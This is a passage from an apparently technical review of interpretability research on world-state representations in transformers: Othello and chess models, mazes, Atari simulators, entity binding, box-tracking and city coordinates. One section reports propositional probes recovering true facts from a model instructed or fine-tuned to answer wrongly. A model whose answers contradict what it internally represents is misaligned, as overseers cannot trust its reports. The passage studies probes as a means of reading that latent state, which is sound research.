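|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid games, championship model (%) | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 |
| Valid games, random-games model (%) | 100 | 99 | 97 | 97 |

The collapse in the championship model is roughly what the 5.17% error rate that Li and colleagues measured would predict. If errors were independent, a model with that rate would complete only about 5% of 58-move games without an illegal move, the same as the championship model's score with 10% of moves replaced. Its 100% score without replacements is more surprising, and suggests that the games it generates on its own stay close to those in its training data.

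Too little data is one possible reason for the failure. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, count 132,588 games in the championship dataset and 23.8 million in the synthetic one, about 180 times as many. Championship games also cover a narrower range of positions.

Davis and colleagues tested for the same property in their chess model, which was also trained on human games, but on 94 million of them. They collected groups of ten or more move sequences that end with the pieces on the same squares, and compared the cosine similarity of activations within each group with that of activations in general. Activations for sequences with the same final position were more similar at every layer. The gap was about 0.5 to 1 standard deviations in the early layers and more than 5 in some of the deepest.

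This suggests that a model trained on human games can still treat different routes to the same position alike. But Davis and colleagues compared activations, not predictions, and two nearly parallel activations can still produce different moves, so the result does not show that the chess model would pass the compression test.

The baseline is also easy to beat. Most positions that many sequences reach probably occur early in the game, so the sequences in a group are likely to have similar lengths and share many moves. A stricter baseline would use sequences of the same length with nearly the same moves but different final boards. Perfect alignment would not be ideal, because the same arrangement of pieces can occur with different castling rights.

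### One move list, two boards

*MetaOthello* trains one model on games with different rules, so the same moves can imply different boards. In the NoMidFlip variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. The board matches that of standard Othello until a move traps three or more discs in a line, and the same sequence of moves may stay legal under both sets of rules for some time afterward.

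For an ambiguous sequence $s$, the best prediction for the next move $x$ is a weighted average over the games $g$:

$$P(x \mid s) = \sum_g P(g \mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[x \in V_g(s)]}{|V_g(s)|}$$

Here $V_g(s)$ is the set of legal moves under the rules of game $g$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if $x$ is in that set and 0 otherwise. To predict well, the model needs information about both boards and about which game is more likely.

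The two games share most of their board representation, as the cross-game edits described earlier suggest. Their directions differ mainly for squares that are likely to hold different discs under the two sets of rules. By layer 8, the probability of such a conflict explains 95% of the variation in how much a square's directions differ.

The study then added a direction for "NoMidFlip rather than ordinary Othello" to the activations. Adding it at layer 5 shifted the predicted moves towards those legal in NoMidFlip, but hardly changed how accurately a probe could read the NoMidFlip board in later layers, even on the squares where the two games' boards differ. So a decoded board does not always determine the moves, because the model can keep the same board information and change which rules or which version of the board it uses.

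Information about which game is being played comes mostly from the layer-4 MLP, one attention head in layer 5 and the layer-5 MLP. In sequences that fit both games, steering these components changed how the model divided its probability among moves that are legal in only one game. Steering one way raised ordinary Othello's share from 48% to 68%, and steering the other way lowered it to 1%. Steering a different layer-5 head along its own learned direction had no effect.

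Removing the three components lowered the total probability of valid moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but it raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%. Most of what these components do would therefore not have shown up in an average over ordinary positions.

The results differed for DelFlank, another variant, in which a move deletes trapped discs instead of flipping them. Very few sequences remain plausible in both DelFlank and the ordinary game beyond about move 12. On longer sequences that were still legal in both, a layer-5 probe decoded the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Steering at layer 5 had no effect. Steering at layer 2 shifted the moves towards DelFlank and raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%, so in this variant the moves and the decoded board did change together.

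### Squares that do not affect the next move

Many squares make no difference to the next move. For example, flipping a disc in a corner may leave every legal move unchanged. A model trained only to predict the next move might therefore ignore such squares. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) finds that game models, when applied to new tasks, tend to treat different boards alike if they have the same legal next moves. The paper concludes that such models often recover "enough of" the board to calculate the next moves.

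Probes on Othello-GPT, however, read nearly all the squares. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why a model might learn squares it does not immediately need. They take one activation and split the training gradient into three parts:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}}$$

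The direct part passes through the activation to the prediction of the next move. The pre-cached part passes through the activation to later predictions, because attention heads at later positions can read it. The shared part does not pass through the activation, but still affects it because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. Learning to track a square at positions where it matters therefore makes the model track that square at other positions too.

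To measure these influences, Rofin and colleagues trained an Othello model and fitted probes to it. They then repeated the training with the same random seed and data order, and calculated how far each part of every update moved the probe readings towards their final values. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals. A positive total means the part helped the model learn the square.

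| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct influence is indistinguishable from zero for squares that do not affect the next move, and most of the learning about them seems to come from shared weights. Probes read these squares less accurately than the others, and the gap grows in deeper layers. A probe's success on one of these squares is therefore not evidence that the model uses it for the current prediction, though the model may use it later in the game.

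Cao and colleagues found that the activations also carry information about illegal moves. They sorted illegal moves into those on occupied squares, those on empty squares where they would trap nothing, and those that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes after layer 5 could separate legal from illegal moves, as expected in a model that is about to predict the legal ones. The probes could also tell the three kinds of illegal move apart. The model doesn't need this distinction to predict the next move, because an ideal prediction gives all illegal moves zero probability. Information about the other player's legal moves could still be useful one turn later.

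The same study tried to detect rule violations without labels by measuring how far the activation shifts from one turn to the next. These shifts tended to become smaller after an illegal move. A score based on this decrease had an AUROC of about 0.68, or about 0.75 when the researchers measured the shifts in the latents of one type of sparse autoencoder. Cao and colleagues leave open whether any of these signals affect the model's moves.

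### What each side would have to show

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) objects that the causal role of boards extracted with probes is not evident. Defenders reply that editing the board representation tests that role directly. A model can use a representation without relying on it alone to produce its output. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), a philosophical paper, accepts that Othello-GPT has a board representation and uses it. But it argues, against a view it attributes to Andrew Ng, that using such a representation for prediction does not by itself amount to understanding the world.

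On this modest reading, most of the evidence in this section is compatible with the board edits. Early move predictions and move-number neurons suggest that the model also has ways to choose moves without using the board, and pattern neurons may be how it gets from the board to the moves. The championship model's failures occurred in a different network, whose board was already harder to read.

Accurate play is not enough to support the stronger claim that the model chooses its moves entirely from the board it represents. In Othello, the board and the player to move determine the correct moves, so any accurate model will look as if it uses the board. An experiment would have to show that replacing everything except the board representation leaves the predictions unchanged. Baldwin's whole-board replacement came close, but it made the probabilities less even.

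To show that a separate route matters, sceptics would have to disable the model's board representation and find that the model still predicts correctly. They could delete the probe directions for the relevant squares from the model's activations and pass the result to its later layers, as the previous section suggested. Late-game positions would be the best test, because a separate route seems most likely there.

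Researchers can use the model's mistakes to test whether it chooses moves from the board it represents, without intervening on the model. When it gives a high probability to an illegal move, they can check whether that move would be legal on the board the probe decodes. If the illegal moves are usually legal on the wrongly decoded boards, and more often than on other boards with the same number of errors, the model is probably choosing from the board it represents. If the probe decodes the relevant squares correctly and the model still favours an illegal move, either the later computation that finds legal moves from the board failed or the model predicted the move without using that board.

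## Do the methods recover world state outside board games?

Researchers have also read world state from models of mazes, video games and text, mostly with linear probes. In most of these settings, listing the full state or specifying how an edit should change the output is harder than in Othello. The best evidence comes from studies that edit the representation and check whether the output fits the changed situation.

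### Mazes

Probe predictions are almost as easy to check for mazes as for board games. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each text lists the open connections between neighbouring cells in random order, gives a start and a target, and then gives the shortest path. The researchers trained linear probes to predict whether there is a wall on each of the four sides of every cell. All the probes read a single activation, at the marker just before the path. In the best model, they were most accurate after layer 2 of 12, where they got more than 90% of walls right. On a 6 × 6 maze without loops, guessing that every outer side is a wall and every inner side is open would be right 65% of the time.

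The text states every connection, so the model doesn't have to compute anything as hard as a disc flip. But it does have to track which cells are connected to each other, because counting how often a cell appears reveals only how many connections it has.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues did not edit the maze. They found that the probes improved during training at about the same time as the model's maze-solving, and they call this "suggestive but incomplete" evidence that the model uses the representation. The model's mistakes could provide the same kind of test as illegal moves in Othello. On one set of 6 × 6 mazes, the model reached the target 99.2% of the time, but only 84.0% of its paths avoided walls. A researcher could check whether the probe also misses the walls that the model crosses.

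In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) edited similar models after earlier attempts with probe directions had failed. They found that attention heads in the first layer gather the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows it, and they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations after that layer. They first contrasted the SAE's latents for mazes with and without a given connection. This worked for some connections but not others, partly because changing a connection can also change the solution path and the latents related to that path.

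They then used decision trees to find the latents that predict each connection. One model, nicknamed Terry, had a single latent for each connection, while another, Stan, also had one that all connections shared. Spies and colleagues think the earlier edits failed because changing the activations along a probe's direction would also change this shared latent. The location of an edit could also matter, because changing only the marker before the path would leave the true connections stored at the semicolons, where later positions can still attend to them.

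Spies and colleagues added a connection by switching its latent on at every semicolon, and removed one by setting its latent to zero. They counted an edit as successful if the model's path changed as the altered maze required. Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. In Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases and removals never did, but the removals were not a fair test because they started from mazes with an extra connection. This made the texts longer than those in Stan's training data, and Stan could not solve such texts even without an edit.

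### Learned game simulators

Some reinforcement-learning systems train in a learned simulator, a network that predicts the next frame of a game. Zhang (*What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, 2026) probed two such simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which generates frames by removing noise. The game's memory gives the true positions of the ball and paddle. The table shows the probes' $R^2$ on Breakout at the best layer.

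| Input and probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Probing for the paddle and the score reveals little about what the simulators learned, because a regression on raw pixels does equally well. The ball is a more informative test, and a linear probe recovers it nearly as well as a nonlinear one. In Pong, probes on both simulators reach at least 0.95 for the ball. The linear probe's success depends on the layer, though. In one of DIAMOND's later layers on Breakout, it gets −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position, while the nonlinear probe gets 0.91. In IRIS, most of what the probes recover is already present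 before the transformer, since probing the part that turns frames into tokens gives 0.83.

The pixel baseline for the ball is also too weak to be a useful comparison. Its negative $R^2$ means it predicts worse than always guessing the average position, so the regression probably overfitted.

As a causal check, Zhang added the probe directions to IRIS's layer-5 activations on Breakout. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96 for each property. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses the representations, but the evidence is weak because the study reports no comparison with a random or placebo direction. Showing that the ball appears further right in the predicted frame after an edit that should move it there would be more convincing. Zhang reports no such edits for Pong or DIAMOND.

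### Entities in a text

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studies BART and T5 on two kinds of text with known states. In Alchemy, each text describes beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. In TextWorld, a player explores rooms and handles objects. A linear probe recovers the final state of a beaker from the vectors for its initial description. This is possible because both models' encoders process the whole text in both directions, so the vectors for an early sentence can reflect later events.

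| Correct (%) | Alchemy, single entities | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, single entities | TextWorld, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most common state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

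The T5 probe closes about 30% of the gap between the best single-entity baseline and a perfect score in Alchemy, and 83% in TextWorld. Both results fall well short of those for Othello, where probes recover the board almost completely.

The intervention gives clearer evidence than the Alchemy scores. Li, Nye and Andreas wrote two texts with the same initial description, one ending with the first beaker being drained and the other with the second being drained. In the encoder's output for the first text, they replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description with those from the other text. The combined vectors correspond to no text the model had read, but they should represent two empty beakers. T5's next instructions were consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. For BART the figures were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%.

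This edit swaps entire vectors, so it shows that the description's vectors carry the beaker's state to the output. It does not test the probe's direction within those vectors.

### Which attribute belongs to whom?

A separate direction for each concept is not enough to describe most situations. "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse." contain the same four concepts, so four probes that detect Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist would give the same readings for both. An Othello probe avoids this problem by learning a direction for every combination of square and state. In text, any name can go with any job, so the number of combinations grows quickly.

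Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that a model marks a name and its attribute with matching tags. Write $E_k$ for the $k$-th name in a text and $A_k$ for its attribute. Their activations are then

$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(E_k) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(A_k) + b_A(k)$$

where the $f$ vectors represent the words and the $b$ vectors are the tags. To answer a question about Greg, the model looks for the attribute whose tag matches his. Exchanging the two names' tags should make it answer that Greg is the physicist.

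Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, use this structure to read whole facts from a 13-billion-parameter model. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. They first identify individual words, such as the countries. To get a vector for each country, they average the activations for that country and subtract the average over all countries, which extends the mean difference to many values. If no country's vector has a large enough dot product with an activation, the probe classifies that activation as containing no country.

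The second step matches attributes to names. It requires a matrix $H$ for which $b_E(k)^\top H\, b_A(k')$ is large only when $k = k'$. Feng and colleagues find it as follows:

1. They average the difference between the second name's activation and the first's over 200 texts with different names. The names should cancel, leaving the difference between the tags. They do the same for attributes.
2. They use these differences to move both names' tags to their midpoint, and both attributes' tags to theirs. The model can then only guess who has which attribute, so the right answer gets a probability of about one half.
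3. They add a small vector $x$ to the first name and $y$ to its attribute, subtract the same vectors from the other pair, and measure the probability of the right answer, $F(x, y)$. It should rise when $x$ and $y$ act as matching tags.

The matrix is the second derivative

$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x, y)$$

The 50 most important directions, out of 5,120, are enough to carry the tags. To assemble the facts, Feng and colleagues compare activations along these directions and assign each attribute to the name whose activation is most similar.

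Exchanging the 50-dimensional components of two names at every layer made the model exchange the names' attributes too, which supports this account. This also worked in texts with three names, although $H$ was computed from texts with two. Distributed alignment search, trained on two-name texts, could swap the first two names but not the second and third. Exchanging components along random directions failed.

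The readout is less reliable than the intervention. The probes recovered all six facts in 97% of simple template texts, 55% of short stories and 26% of stories in Spanish. Asking the model directly gave 100%, 93% and 40%. Some of the probes' errors come from the first step, since the food reader identified the right foods in only 58% of the Spanish stories.

Feng and colleagues then put "Always answer the opposite." before the template texts. Direct questions recovered all six facts in only 7% of cases, while the probes still did so in 98%. The probes' success is partly expected, because the model needs the right answer to produce the opposite one. In a harder test, they fine-tuned the model to answer wrongly about Spanish texts. The average overlap between the probes' facts and the true ones (shared facts divided by all facts in either set) fell only from 0.78 to 0.68, while the model's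 answers had no overlap with the truth. Probes can therefore recover facts that the model's answers contradict.

Matching tags may not be the whole mechanism. With three names, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second from the third. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied nine models and found that tags based on position become unreliable in the middle of a long list, where the models also rely on two other mechanisms.

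### When the state changes

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested language models on texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what the boxes contain, describes objects being put in, removed or moved, and ends with a query such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last token of the query. Probes for the location of every object mentioned were less than 30% accurate (chance was about 12%). Probes for whether an object was in the queried box were nearly 90% accurate (chance was 50%).

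The model therefore seems to work out the contents of one box when it reads the query, without first assembling a record of all seven at that position. In Othello, a legal move could be anywhere, so predicting each move requires information about the whole board, which may be why Othello-GPT keeps a complete board at each position. CodeLlama also reads from left to right, so unlike BART and T5 it cannot update the vectors for the initial description after reading later text.

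Tang and colleagues also looked for a signal that an object had been removed. In a phrase such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could read this signal at both the object and the box number, and were more accurate at the box number. Erasing the probe's directions at the object, in early layers, brought the removed object back into the model's answer. Erasing them at the box number did not, so higher probe accuracy did not identify the better place to edit.

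If the removal signal is attached to the object alone, the model should sometimes treat an object as removed even when the instruction names the wrong box. Tang and colleagues tested this with texts that put a hat in Box 3 and then say to remove it from Box 0, which should have no effect. CodeLlama wrongly left the object out of its real box in 84% of such cases, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 49%. Erasing the signal at the best layer restored the object in 66% and 59% of these failures, respectively. Few results outside board games connect a representation to behaviour this closely, because the intervention led to a new prediction about ordinary inputs that proved correct.

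### Places on a map

A city's coordinates are a different kind of state, because a model has to learn them in training rather than work them out from the input. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran place names through Llama 2 models. They then predicted latitude and longitude from the activation at the last token using ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights. Garg later measured how well a regression could predict the coordinates from spelling alone, using the sequences of two to four characters in each name.

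| Places | $R^2$ from spelling | Probe $R^2$, 7B model | Probe $R^2$, 70B model | Share of headroom recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70 and 77 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63 and 75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17 and 4 |

The spelling of a place name can reveal a lot about its location, and some inputs name the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The probes still predict location much better than spelling alone does for the world and the United States, so the models must supply information that the names do not. For New York City, the probes do not clearly beat spelling, whose score has a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the larger model's result. Many of the New York names contain a borough or a number, so the probe scores are no evidence that the models have a map of the city.

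These comparisons do not test whether a model uses the coordinates. Such a test would be hard to score, because no rule determines which words should change if a city moves 500 kilometres north. Regression also suits a continuous quantity better than a mean difference, which requires dividing places into two groups, such as north and south. Even regression on the coordinates may miss part of the structure. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses the same data and looks for curved functions of place and date that the activations represent linearly.

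### What is missing outside games

An Othello researcher can list all 64 squares and be sure that nothing else on the board affects which moves are legal. With text, researchers have to choose which properties to probe for. Feng and colleagues use names, countries, jobs and foods, so their probes would miss anything else the model tracks.

Labels are less certain too. Feng and colleagues had another language model rewrite their template texts as stories, which may have lost or altered some facts. The labels also apply to a whole text, so the researchers had to estimate which tokens carried each fact. In TextWorld, some facts can't be labeled true or false because the player hasn't explored far enough, so the probe needs a third answer, "unknown".

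Contrast pairs are harder to build because changing one fact often changes others. In the box texts, an object can be removed only if it is there, so many of the obvious pairs describe impossible events. Feng and colleagues chose their facts at random, which keeps correlations between facts from distorting the averages. Ordinary text has many such correlations, for example between jobs and gender. When Feng and colleagues tested jobs and gender together, their readout matched people to the stereotypical gender for their job too often, though less often than the model's own answers did.

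Without a rule for scoring edits, researchers often measure how much the output changes, as Zhang did, but this doesn't distinguish a correct change from damage. Settings that improve a probe can also make interventions based on it less precise. *H-Probes* (2026), which looks for tree structures in language models, found that probes improved as they used more principal components of the activations, up to 50. However, deleting the structures they found also became less targeted, so the study used 10 components.

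None of these studies compares a trained probe with a mean difference on the same world state. The language-model evidence about which method to choose therefore still comes mainly from studies of properties such as truthfulness and sentiment.
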